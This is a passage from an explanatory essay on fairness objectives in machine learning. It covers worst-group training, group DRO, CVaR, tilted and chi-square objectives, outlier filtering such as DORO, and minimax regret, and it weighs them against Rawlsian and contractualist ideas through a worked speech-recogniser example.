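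Their measure gives small groups less weight to keep the statistics manageable. It multiplies the difference between a group's result and the overall result by the group's share of the population. A group passes if the product is below a threshold. The tenth speaker makes up 1 per cent of the recogniser's users. Her loss under Model B is 0.70 and the average is 0.205. Applied to error rates, the measure therefore gives 0.01 × 0.495, or about 0.005. An auditor with a threshold of 0.01 would pass Model B, even if it got every one of her words wrong.

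Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the very groups that most need one, and gives developers a reason to collect less data about them. Suppose a system is right for 85 per cent of people overall but for only 15 per cent of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data. The weighted disparity is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 2 per cent, the disparity doubles to 0.014, though the system works exactly as before. (The paper prints the new share as 0.2, but its result of 0.014 requires 0.02.)

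A worst-group objective gives a tiny group the same standing as a huge one, so it avoids this objection. But it can focus training on a group that only appears to do badly because its sample was unlucky. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard and deciding who has the burden of proof. An optimist accepts a model unless the data show that some group falls below the standard, while a pessimist rejects it unless the data show that every group meets it. If a model is right for six of the ten people sampled from a group, their formula gives a range of about 0.35 to 0.85 for its true accuracy. With a minimum of 0.7, the optimist accepts the model and the pessimist rejects it. The pessimist's rule gives the developer a reason to recruit more people from the group, because more data would narrow the range.

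Some methods can get more out of a small sample. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a test for very small groups that doesn't depend on large-sample approximations. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) suggests learning about black women partly from data on black men, but only in very specific circumstances, since the two groups may differ in the respect that matters.

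### Picture groups, uncertain members and inferred groups

Much of the research on worst-group training uses groups that contain no people. The Waterbirds benchmark, for example, has 4,795 training pictures, made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and each combination of bird type and background type forms one of four groups. The smallest group has 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. These groups help test whether a model relies on the background, but they include no one who could have a complaint about the model's errors. A good worst-group score on Waterbirds is evidence about a training method, but it doesn't show that the method protects any person.

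Groups of this kind can represent people's complaints when the data are about people. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) sorts people into six groups by race and by whether they earn more than $50,000, which the model also has to predict. White people who earn $50,000 or less make up about 64 per cent of the data, and black people who earn more than that make up about 1 per cent, or 555 people. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 0.08 with average-loss training and 0.56 with group DRO. If a lender used such a model, a black applicant with a good income who was misclassified as a low earner would have a serious complaint, shared by anyone in the same position. Average accuracy for all black applicants could hide that complaint if the model classified low earners correctly.

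Group DRO normally assigns each example to exactly one group, but some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water, and some people have grown up with two accents. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replace the single group label with a probability of belonging to each group. An example with a 50 per cent chance of belonging to a group counts half as much in that group's average as an example that certainly belongs. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, their method reached 89.4 per cent worst-group accuracy with group labels on 988 pictures. Group DRO reached 88.7 per cent with labels on 182,637 pictures, which is about the same given the variation between runs.

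Probabilities are suitable when the developer is unsure of a fact, such as which accent is in a recording, but less suitable for a speaker who belongs to both groups. If an accent classifier gives the tenth speaker a 50 per cent chance of having the minority accent, the minority's average loss under B falls from 0.25 to (9 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.70) / 9.5, or about 0.226. The other half of her loss goes into the majority's average, where it makes almost no difference among 90 people. If the groups could overlap, she would count fully in both.

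Developers who have no group labels can use an algorithm to infer groups from patterns in the data. *ProME* (2026) trains on inferred groups, but it selects and tests the final model using labelled groups that each benchmark's designers defined beforehand. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) likewise assumes that the groups are known in advance, perhaps because another procedure has already discovered them. In both cases, someone has decided which groups matter before anyone can evaluate whether the model serves them well.

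### Training on one set of groups to protect another

Alloula and colleagues tested the assumption that a developer who wants a model to work well for both sexes should train with men and women as the groups. They trained 306 models on handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments, using group DRO and three other methods. They compared up to 15 ways of forming the training groups while keeping the test groups fixed.

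In the X-ray experiment, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers selected the training images so that the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95 per cent of cases for one sex and 80 per cent for the other. In the test images it matched only half the time, so a model that had learned to look for pacemakers did badly. Because the shortcut was more reliable for one sex during training, it could also make the model appear to have a sex bias.

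Grouping by sex can't remove the shortcut, because the pacemaker still matches the diagnosis in 80 to 95 per cent of the weighted images, however much weight the training gives to either sex. Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis together helps, because the training can then give more weight to images where the shortcut fails, until the pacemaker matches the diagnosis in only half of the weighted images.

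Alloula and colleagues measured accuracy for the worse-served of the two groups that a developer would want to protect (the two sexes, in the X-ray data). The averages for group DRO and a resampling method were:

- average-loss training, with no groups: 0.705
- training on the groups to be protected: 0.694
- training on groups that combine the shortcut with the correct answer: 0.779
- training on groups that combine all three attributes: 0.792
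- training on random groups: 0.693

The drop from 0.705 to 0.694 is smaller than the variation between runs, so grouping by the protected attribute did not help on this measure, but it was not clearly harmful either. It did, however, reduce overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Splitting groups more finely made no significant difference, and the two methods still worked well when up to 10 per cent of the group labels were wrong.

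The researchers had built a known bias into these datasets, whereas a developer rarely knows which shortcut a model has learned. Other causes of poor performance, such as having too few examples from a group, might call for different groupings. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can truthfully claim to have trained for the worse-served sex when the training improved results for neither sex. Alloula and colleagues don't recommend changing the groups used in testing. To make a claim about men and women, a developer still has to measure results for each, whichever groups were used in training.

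### Who counts as least advantaged

Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, points out that Rawls's difference principle concerns the people with the least income or wealth, and that Rawls didn't define this group by race or sex. Researchers who apply the principle to protected groups therefore can't justify their choice of groups just by citing Rawls, and need their own argument for it.

Rawls also limited the comparison to people "within the normal range", because he thought extreme cases would arouse pity and distort our moral judgement. This restriction may be reasonable for designing the basic institutions of an economy, but for a speech recogniser it could exclude people with a severe stammer or with slurred speech after a stroke, whom the system may well serve worst.

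An insurance example shows why a Rawlsian might still want some limit on which groups count. In a mutual insurance company, owned by its customers, each member pays 50 for cover against a loss of 1,000, and software decides which claims are valid. A member who suffers the loss and has a valid claim wrongly refused ends up 1,050 worse off, compared with 1,000 without insurance. If wrongly refused claimants count as a group, they are the least advantaged, and the difference principle favours abolishing the company. If we leave the software's mistakes out of the definition of the groups, every member pays 50 and no longer has to fear losing 1,000. The disagreement over whether to judge by outcomes or by prospects therefore becomes a disagreement about which group is worst off.

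A developer also has to decide whose losses count. For example, the data used to train a system that predicts reoffending cover only people who have been through the courts, but the system's mistakes also affect future victims of crime and taxpayers who pay for needless imprisonment. A worst-group objective leaves out anyone who isn't in the data, however the developer divides the data into groups.

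Critics of Rawlsian fairness in language technology have identified two practices that exploit this loophole. In one, companies first build a product for the people who are easiest to serve, such as young English speakers in cities, and promise that everyone else will benefit later. The critics cite a Danish speech recogniser whose developer collected recordings from people aged 20 to 30 in Denmark's largest cities, and which worked well for young city-dwellers but very poorly for others.

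Companies also test products on a representative sample of current users, but people whom a product serves badly tend to stop using it and drop out of the sample. If the tenth speaker gives up on Model B, the minority's average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.20, so the worst-group figure improves even though the developer hasn't changed the model.

These critics would prefer to require roughly equal performance across groups. This wouldn't close either loophole by itself, since a developer can equalise losses among current users and ignore everybody else. Diana and colleagues also point out that developers can achieve equality by making a system worse for the groups it serves well, without helping anyone. Counting the people the product leaves out, and recording the loss they suffer when it is no use to them, would be more effective. Developers would then need evidence for the promise that these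 people will benefit later, because they are the worst-off group until the benefits arrive.

### Arbitrary groups and the lone objector

If developers should recognise more groups, they need some principle for deciding where to stop. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, prove that an imperfect procedure can't be fair to every group that anyone might define, because it will treat at least two morally arbitrary groups unequally. Their proof covers procedures that give a yes-or-no answer and always give the same answer in the same case, such as an idealised court. Suppose an imperfect court convicts one innocent defendant and acquits another. If we put the first in one group and the second in another, the rate of wrongful conviction is 100 per cent in the first group and zero in the second. Kearns and colleagues similarly observe that any imperfect classifier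 is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

A worst-group objective doesn't require equal treatment, so the proof doesn't refute it directly. But if every possible group counts, including groups of one, the objective can become useless for yes-or-no decisions. Each person's loss is either 0 or 1, so every model that makes a mistake has a worst-person loss of 1. A model that wrongly refuses one applicant ties with a model that wrongly refuses a thousand. A contractualist who lets numbers break ties, as Scanlon did in 1998, can still choose the first model, but the worst-person objective alone gives no reason to prefer it. This problem mostly doesn't arise for the recogniser, because each speaker says many words and so her loss can take many values.

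Cangiotti and Loi take their result as a reason to look for a theory of which groups matter. Silva finds one in the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who sees racism and sexism as disadvantages that institutions and everyday habits maintain, often without anybody intending them. Silva starts from a real lesson in Iowa in which a teacher told her class that blue-eyed children were better than brown-eyed children and gave the blue-eyed children extra playtime. Silva then imagines the arrangement lasting for weeks, with the brown-eyed children kept in a back corner, until the teacher no longer notices when a clever brown-eyed girl raises her hand. Eye colour did not matter in the classroom until the teacher gave out privileges by it, and afterwards it affected everything from playtime to who could answer a question.

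On this account, a developer should count speakers with the minority accent as a group if employers and schools already treat them as less competent, because the recogniser's errors would add to a disadvantage they face elsewhere. People whose surnames have seven letters face no such disadvantage, so the developer can ignore them as a group. This is a good answer to the problem of arbitrary groups, and it explains why most lists begin with race and sex.

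However, protecting only socially significant groups gives the tenth speaker very little. Suppose Model B fails on her voice because of its unusual pitch, which nobody has held against her. Her only socially significant group is her accent group, and B gives that group the lowest average loss of any model. Her own loss is still the highest of anyone's. Under the individualist restriction, she can object to that loss without showing that society has mistreated other people with voices like hers.

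Social position is therefore a better reason for giving a complaint extra weight, or for looking for it first, than for deciding who may complain at all. Contractualists can accept the proof about arbitrary groups because they answer to individuals. They still need groups in practice, because a developer can't measure the loss of someone who has never used the system and must predict it from some description of her. Binns similarly regards measures of "individual" fairness as a special case of group fairness, because they still generalise across people with the same recorded features.

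### Who gains from a new group, and who decides

Recognising a group changes losses for people outside it as well as for its members. The next table shows each person's loss as the developer first divides the speakers by accent and then gives the tenth speaker her own group.

| Speakers | No groups (Model A) | Accent groups (Model B) | Tenth speaker separate (Model C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 majority speakers | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
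| Each of the other nine minority speakers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| The tenth minority speaker | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

When the developer recognises the minority accent, the losses of nine of its speakers halve, but the tenth speaker's loss rises from 0.40 to 0.70. If the developer then gives her a separate group, she and the majority do better and the other nine do worse. The nine therefore have a selfish reason to insist that the minority is a single community, while the majority has a selfish reason to support separating her from it.

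Splitting a group never lowers a model's worst-group loss, so a developer who has to publish that figure has a reason to resist every split. Asking about age, pitch or stammering can only worsen the figure for an existing model or leave it unchanged. Himmelreich and colleagues hold that a fairness measure shouldn't discourage developers from collecting data, but a published worst-group figure does discourage them unless someone else chooses the groups.

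Companies often choose which groups to protect. Kearns and colleagues cite a 2017 ProPublica investigation of Facebook's hate speech rules. Facebook protected any group defined by a combination of listed attributes, so black women counted as a group in their own right. The attributes that Kearns and colleagues quote include race, sex, religious affiliation and serious disability, but not age or accent.

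Silva would give the people who bear the disadvantage a larger role in choosing the groups. Following Young, he argues that sexist and racist habits often go unnoticed until those who suffer from them meet, compare experiences and name them. A developer could act on this by letting users report failures and propose groups, and having people outside the company decide which proposals to accept. This would help speakers of a minority accent who already know one another. It would do much less for the tenth speaker, who may not know of anyone else with her problem. To find her, the developer would have to rank individual speakers by their test losses and try to work out what the voices of those with the highest losses have in common.

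## Training on the worst-off people without naming groups

A developer who has no group labels, or who doubts that anyone has found the right groups, can work directly with individual losses. The simplest way is the worst-person objective, which Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, state as a formula:

> worst-person objective: min over models m of [ max over i of L(m, i) ]

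Here L(m, i) is the loss of model m for person i. If loss fairly measures a complaint, this is Suikkanen's version of Scanlon's rule.

The worst cases change as the model changes, so training has to keep finding them. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's algorithm draws half of its training cases at random and half according to weights that rise for cases the model does badly on. *Thinking Inside the Ball*, by Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues, greatly reduces the computation for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no local minimum higher than the global one. For a million losses and a tolerance of 0.01, its formula gives about 22 million evaluations, compared with about 10 billion for earlier methods, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

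### From the average to the maximum

Developers can also choose a compromise between the average and the maximum. The worst-share objective minimises the average loss of the worst-served fraction of people, which statisticians call conditional value at risk (CVaR). Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give it in a form that a computer can minimise, where a is the fraction and t is a threshold:

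> worst-share objective: min over m and t of [ t + (1/a) × mean over i of max(L(m, i) − t, 0) ]

The best threshold is the loss at which the worst-served fraction begins, and people with losses below it add nothing to the formula's result. For Model B with a = 0.1, the threshold is 0.20 and only the tenth speaker's loss is above it, so the formula gives 0.20 + 10 × (0.50 / 100) = 0.25.

*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) describes such objectives as a game in which an opponent divides a total weight of 1 among the n people in the data to maximize the weighted average loss. Without a limit on individual weights, the opponent puts all the weight on the worst-off person, which gives the worst-person objective. If no one can receive more than 1/(a × n), the opponent must spread the weight over the worst-off fraction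 a of people, which gives the worst-share objective.

Another way to restrain the opponent is to limit how far the weights may move from equality. This gives the worst case over all distributions near the data:

> nearby-distribution objective: min over m of [ max over weights q with D(q) ≤ r of Σ q(i) × L(m, i) ]
>
> where D(q) = n × Σ (q(i) − 1/n)²

D is the chi-square divergence, one of several measures of distance between distributions. With r = 0, the weights must stay equal, so the objective is the average. With r = n − 1, all the weight can go to one person, so the objective is the maximum.

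The tilted objective makes high losses count for more by means of an exponential:

> tilted objective: min over m of (1/λ) × log[ mean over i of exp(λ × L(m, i)) ]

The tilted objective approaches the average as λ approaches zero and the maximum as λ grows. In *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, Rigobon (2023) interprets λ as a person's risk aversion behind Rawls's veil of ignorance and credits the formula to *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020). He prefers objectives defined over individuals because the usual worst-group objective is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them.

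### The share replaces the partition

The table gives the average loss of the worst-served people under each recogniser as the developer counts fewer of them.

| People counted | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | **0.085** | 0.205 | 0.165 | A |
| Worst-served 50 | **0.12** | 0.21 | 0.18 | A |
| Worst-served 20 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | All tie |
| Worst-served 10 | 0.40 | **0.25** | 0.30 | B |
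| Worst-served 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | B and C tie |
| Worst-served 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | **0.30** | C |

The developer never mentions accent, but counting 100, 10 or 1 people leads to the same three models as the different partitions did. The share of people counted now determines the model, as the choice of groups did before, and a developer can't work out the right share from the losses alone.

The share does have one great advantage over a list of groups, which is that it also limits the average loss of groups nobody has thought of. No ten people can have a higher average loss than the ten worst-served, so under Model B the average for every group of ten or more is at most 0.25. This also helps in choosing between Models D and E, which differed in how they treated combinations of age and sex. Model D gives 50 of its 100 users a loss of 0.40, while Model E gives everyone 0.28, so any share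 of up to one half selects E, even if the developer never thought to combine age with sex.

But when the worst-off share contains ten people, the objective still adds up their gains, and it selects B over C for the same reason that grouping by accent did.

The tenth speaker fares better under the chi-square and tilted objectives. The chi-square objective switches directly from A to C when r reaches about 1.8, and the tilted objective does so when λ reaches about 8.8. Neither ever selects B, because both give a person more weight the higher her loss is, whereas the worst-share objective weights everyone within the share equally. Under B with λ = 10, the tilted objective gives the tenth speaker exp(10 × 0.50), or about 148, times the weight of any other user.

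A large enough majority can still outweigh the minority under the tilted objective. The objective ranks A above C whenever majority speakers outnumber minority speakers by more than exp(0.25 × λ) to one. With λ = 20, that ratio is about 148, so roughly 1,500 majority speakers would outweigh ten minority speakers. For any finite λ, the objective would also rank leaving Jones in the transmitter room above rescuing him if the television audience were large enough.

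A percentage share has the same weakness. If the majority grows from 90 to 9,000, the worst-served 10 per cent becomes 901 people, at least 891 of them majority speakers. Their average loss is about 0.054 under A and 0.152 under C, so the objective selects A. To keep the result from depending on the size of the majority, a developer has to fix the number of people in the share instead of the percentage.

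### When badly served users leave

When badly served users give up on a system, their losses drop out of all these objectives too. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) responded to this problem with an early and influential method for training without group labels. The paper treats accuracy as a resource to distribute among users by Rawls's difference principle.

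In their model, the users belong to groups that the developer can't see. The developer retrains the system every round on whoever is still using it:

> users in group k next round = users in group k now × fraction who stay + new arrivals

The fraction of a group's users who stay falls as the group's average loss rises, so average-loss training can turn a fair starting point into an unfair one. Suppose half of the users want the answer −1 and half want 1, the model must give everyone the same number, and the loss is the squared error. The answer with the lowest average loss is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If the fraction who stay is exp(−loss), about 37 per cent of each group remains. If one group then becomes slightly larger by chance, the answer with the lowest average loss moves towards that group, its loss falls and more of its members stay. Under the researchers' equations, a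 small imbalance grows by about 10 per cent each round.

Their remedy is to minimise the chi-square objective in every round. It puts a ceiling on the average loss of any group, known or unknown, that makes up at least a share s of the users:

> average loss of group k ≤ max over q with D(q) ≤ r of Σ q(i) × L(m, i), where r = (1/s − 1)²

The proof is short. Putting all the weight on the members of group k is one of the reweightings that this r allows, and the right-hand side is the highest loss under any of them. To compute the right-hand side, they use another threshold formula:

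> min over t of [ t + √(1 + r) × √( mean over i of max(L(m, i) − t, 0)² ) ]

(The paper puts an extra factor of 2 in front of r, which doesn't follow from its definition of distance.) Squaring gives people far above the threshold much more weight than people just above it.

For a group that makes up a tenth of the users (s = 0.1), the published r is 81. Moving all the weight onto a tenth of the users needs only r = 1/s − 1 = 9, so the published value is safe but larger than necessary. With r = 9, the ceiling is 0.40 for Model A, 0.354 for B and 0.30 for C, while the minority's actual average losses are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.30. The ceiling is exact for A and C, where all minority speakers have the same loss, and too high for B, where their losses differ.

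Hashimoto and colleagues treat this looseness as a weakness because training may concentrate on a few unlucky people in a group that does well on average. That worry is fair if the aim is to protect groups. Under the individualist restriction, the looseness is a merit, because it comes from the tenth speaker's loss of 0.70 and makes B score worse than C.

The researchers also prove that no group's share of users falls below the assumed minimum if the robust loss stays below a certain limit in every round. They admit this condition is hard to verify in practice.

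The first test of the method was a simulation with two groups of 1,000 users and 1,000 new arrivals per group in each round. Users left in proportion to the system's errors. One classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for either group was right only half the time for the other. With average-loss training, accuracy for the group that became the minority collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With the robust objective, it stayed at about 80 per cent. In another test with a minority of only 1 per cent, accuracy for that minority was still 75 per cent.

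The user study tested an autocomplete system, which suggests the next word as someone types. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, varying the share of African-American English from 10 to 90 per cent. They assigned each of 1,000 online workers to one of ten systems and one of the two dialects. Each worker retyped ten tweets, rated the experience from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user population would change over time. The robust objective raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share of its users who stayed from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

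This is better evidence than a test on stored data, because people used the systems. However, the workers were copying other people's tweets and didn't necessarily speak the dialect themselves, and the departures over time were simulated. Workers' comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss was not an exact measure of what they cared about.

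Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it focuses on may not match groups with a history of disadvantage. Yes-or-no decisions create another problem, because when every loss is 0 or 1, the average loss of the worst-served share depends only on the total number of errors. Suppose a lender has 100 creditworthy applicants, ten of them from a minority. Model F wrongly refuses eight people, all from the minority, and Model G wrongly refuses nine, only one of them from the minority. Among the worst-served ten, the average loss is 0.8 under F and 0.9 under G, so the objective selects F. A worst-group objective would select G, because the minority's average loss is 0.8 under F and 0.1 under G. The group labels contain information about each applicant's prospects that the list of individual errors omits.

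### Why the worst-person objective is hard to use

The person with the highest recorded loss may be somebody whose data are wrong. Suppose a model must predict the same number for 100 people. The correct values for 99 of them range from 9 to 11, but a typing error has recorded the last as 1,000. The prediction with the lowest maximum error is then 504.5, which is useless to everyone. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler warn that a single outlier can make the result meaningless. If someone attached the wrong transcript to one speaker's recordings, all three recognisers might have a loss of about 1.0 for that speaker, so they would tie and the objective would not favour C.

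Zhai and colleagues found that the softer objectives have the same problem. They trained a small neural network to predict reoffending from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with 5,049 training cases. Under the worst-share and chi-square objectives, accuracy fluctuated during training and was lower than with average-loss training. They then removed the 200 cases with the highest losses, retrained the model and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 cases. Both objectives then worked well. When they flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels, average-loss training did only slightly worse, but the other two did much worse.

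The experiment shows that wrong labels can ruin these objectives. But the 1,000 deleted cases were a fifth of the people in the training data, and nobody had checked whether their records were wrong. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine cases. Some of these defendants may have behaved differently from what the model predicted, and a defendant wrongly predicted to reoffend has an obvious complaint about the model.

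A second difficulty is that a data point is often not a person. Hashimoto and colleagues treat each user as one data point, but a speech recogniser is trained on many recordings of each speaker. If the developer applies the objective to recordings, training may concentrate on one sentence drowned out by a passing lorry and neglect a speaker whom the system mishears in every sentence. The worst-served tenth of recordings might even consist of every speaker's noisiest ones. To stay close to the individualist restriction, the developer should average each speaker's losses before comparing speakers. This requires knowing who made each recording, but not which groups they belong to.

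Finally, a large neural network may be able to memorise every training case, including those with wrong labels. All its training losses are then zero, which minimises both the average and the maximum. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler note that the two objectives therefore have the same solutions whenever some model fits every case perfectly. They argue that minimising the maximum can still help because it forces the model to finish learning rare cases, which it may never quite do when trained on the average loss.

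They tested their method on a network that had to tell faces from other parts of photographs. It reached a test error of 0.14 per cent after 27 passes through the data, while ordinary training was still at 0.35 per cent after 14,000. But to make sure that a perfect fit was possible, they first discarded every picture that an earlier network had got wrong, from both the training and the test data. This reduced the faces from about 32,000 to 28,000, so the results exclude the hardest one in eight. Some of the discarded pictures may not have been faces, since an automatic detector had found them.

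### Which high losses to ignore

Most repairs let the training ignore a few of the highest losses. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest allowing the algorithm to set aside up to K cases and minimise the maximum loss over the rest. With K = 1, the highest remaining loss is 0.40 under Model A, 0.20 under B and 0.30 under C. The objective therefore selects B and sets aside the tenth speaker, whom it was supposed to protect, although the repair was meant to deal with one bad recording.

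Their other suggestion is to train on a small random sample, in the hope that it contains no outliers. This works only if genuine rare cases far outnumber outliers. In their example, keeping the chance of failure to at most 3 per cent requires about 4,600 rare cases for every outlier. The method can't protect someone who is the only person of her kind in the data.

Zhai and colleagues' method, DORO, drops the small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each training step and applies the worst-share or chi-square objective to the rest. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a different robust method. Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, the CelebA photographs and CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The table gives accuracy for the worst-served group, in per cent.

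| Training objective | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| Worst share | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| Worst share with DORO | 69.1 | **72.2** | **68.0** |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | **69.2** | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on the corresponding unfiltered objective every time, although the difference between 67.8 and 68.3 on CelebA is well within the margin of error. It also beat average-loss training on all three datasets, though by less than half a point on COMPAS. Although the training itself used no group labels, the researchers used them to decide which version of each model to keep, and found it very hard to choose well without them.

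Accuracy for the worst-served group fell when the filter became too large, and the best results in one comparison came from dropping 0.5 per cent of cases. In some experiments the researchers dropped 1 per cent at each step. CelebA's smallest group made up only about 0.8 per cent of the pictures, so a filter of that size could in principle drop every member of the group.

Zhai and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the worst group's loss, but it can be too high to be useful. If 1 per cent of the recogniser's data were bad and the smallest group made up a tenth of users, the limit would be at least 0.64, well above the minority's average loss under any of the three models.

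Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO's algorithm isn't guaranteed to come close to the best solution. They note that the worst-share objective puts all its weight on the largest losses, which is the opposite of what a method for resisting bad data should do. Their own method has such a guarantee, even if an adversary replaces a small fraction of the training data with anything. The error in the objective grows with the square root of that fraction, so four times as much bad data doubles it. The guarantee covers simple models with convex losses and assumes that the features of genuine cases don't vary too widely. A genuine speaker with a very unusual voice could therefore still count as an outlier.

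The method also uses a different measure of distance, which limits how far people's features may shift. For the models that Li and colleagues study, the worst-case loss then equals the average loss plus a penalty on large weights in the model (a form of regularisation). The penalty doesn't depend on who has the high losses, so the objective gives no extra weight to the worst off. A developer could truthfully call such a model "distributionally robust" even though its training never singled out the people it served worst.

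Another approach is to look at how a loss behaves during training. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives extra weight to high-loss cases while training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, after the researchers had corrupted 10 or 20 per cent of the labels. The method still did better than giving extra weight to random cases. The researchers attribute this to mislabelled cases having erratic losses, while cases from under-represented groups have steadily high ones. This is promising, because steadiness is a better reason to trust a high loss than its size alone. But random label errors in pictures are an easy case. If transcribers regularly misunderstood an accent, the errors would be steady too, and the extra weight would push the model to reproduce them.

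Developers can also use their knowledge of the subject to decide which records look wrong. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) does this when training on data held separately by several organisations. In its income data, most people with capital gains above $20,000 also earn more than $50,000 a year. The method treats the few with lower incomes as suspected outliers and reduces their influence on training. The paper reports better accuracy for minority groups. Some of these records may well be errors, but others could belong to people with modest incomes who made one large sale, and the method gives their records less weight because they are unusual.

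A developer can't tell from a high loss alone whether a record is wrong or the model is failing a real person. Someone has to check the source, by listening to the recording or looking up the court file. For the recogniser this would take very little time, since only one speaker in 100 has a loss above 0.20 under Model B.

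## Measuring a complaint by loss or by what the person could have had

A person can have a high loss even when the developer hasn't made a bad choice of model. If all of a speaker's recordings come from a noisy factory floor, perhaps no available model could get more than half of her words right. Another speaker may have a much lower loss, but could have had almost none if the developer had chosen a different model. A person's shortfall, which machine-learning researchers call regret, is the difference between their loss under the chosen model and the lowest loss they could have had under an available alternative. A worst-group objective is based only on losses, not shortfalls.

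In *Should Losses Count?*, Voorhoeve quotes an early paper on contractualism in which Scanlon compares people's "gains, losses, and levels of welfare", and examines a reading of it called the Complaint Model. On this reading, a person's complaint against an option is larger the worse off it leaves her and the more she loses compared with the option that is best for her.

In Voorhoeve's example, a council can either improve a park for Bob or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea. With the park, Ann's well-being is 49 and Bob's is 52. Without the wall, Ann's is 79 and Bob's is 48. Maximin favours the park because the worse-off person then has 49 instead of 48, even though Ann forgoes 30 points so that Bob can have 4 more. To combine levels with losses, Voorhoeve takes the square root of each person's well-being, which makes a point count for more when someone has less. A person's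 complaint is the difference between their square roots under the two options. Ann's complaint against the park is 1.9 and Bob's complaint against removing the wall is 0.3, so the council should remove the wall. If Bob's well-being were 4 with the park and 0 without it, his complaint would be 2.0 and the council should choose the park.

### The escalator case

*Prioritarianism, Population Ethics, and Competing Claims* (Otsuka, 2022) describes an escalator with 100 steps and one person on each. People on higher steps have better lives. In the first option, Person 1 is on step 1, Person 2 is on step 2, and so on up to Person 100. In the second, Person 1 moves from the bottom step to the top, and everyone else moves down one step.

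Someone is on the bottom step in both options, so maximin is indifferent between them. The average and the worst-share, chi-square and tilted objectives are also indifferent, because they depend only on the list of losses and not on who has which loss. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) sets out a large family of objectives between the average and the maximum. These also depend only on people's levels of benefit or harm, not on what anyone could have had.

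But Person 1 is 99 steps lower in the first option than in the second, while nobody is more than one step lower in the second than in the first. A rule that minimises the largest shortfall therefore selects the second option. A utilitarian sum ranks the two options equally, because moving from the first to the second gains Person 1 99 steps and loses the other 99 people one step each. Pairwise comparison instead weighs Person 1's loss of 99 steps against a single other person's loss of one.

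Otsuka (2017), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, calls indifferent rules anonymous because they don't compare how the same person would fare under different options. He classes Rawls's difference principle as anonymous, although some of Rawls's arguments for it do make that comparison. Contractualists have to make it, since justifying a choice to someone includes telling her how she would have fared otherwise.

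### Noisy data and minimax regret

Ignoring shortfalls can cause serious harm when one group's data are noisier than another's. In the next example, the lowest loss any available model can achieve is 0.30 for Group 1, whose recordings are noisy, and 0.05 for Group 2.

| | Group 1's loss | Group 2's loss | Highest loss | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available for each group | 0.30 | 0.05 | | |
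| Model P | 0.30 | 0.25 | **0.30** | 0.20 |
| Model Q | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.32 | **0.02** |

The worst-group objective selects P. Compared with Q, P makes two fewer errors per hundred words for Group 1 and nineteen more for Group 2. Group 2 still has the lower loss, so its complaint does not affect the choice. Minimising the largest shortfall selects Q instead.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, turn this idea into a training objective:

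> minimax regret: min over models m of [ max over groups g of ( L(m, g) − L*(g) ) ]
>
> where L*(g) is the lowest loss that any available model achieves for group g

If L* is the same for every group, the worst-group objective and minimax regret select the same model, because subtracting L* lowers every group's loss by the same amount. In the example from the Stanford notes, each group has a line through the origin that fits it perfectly, so L* is zero for every group and both rules choose a slope of 1.58.

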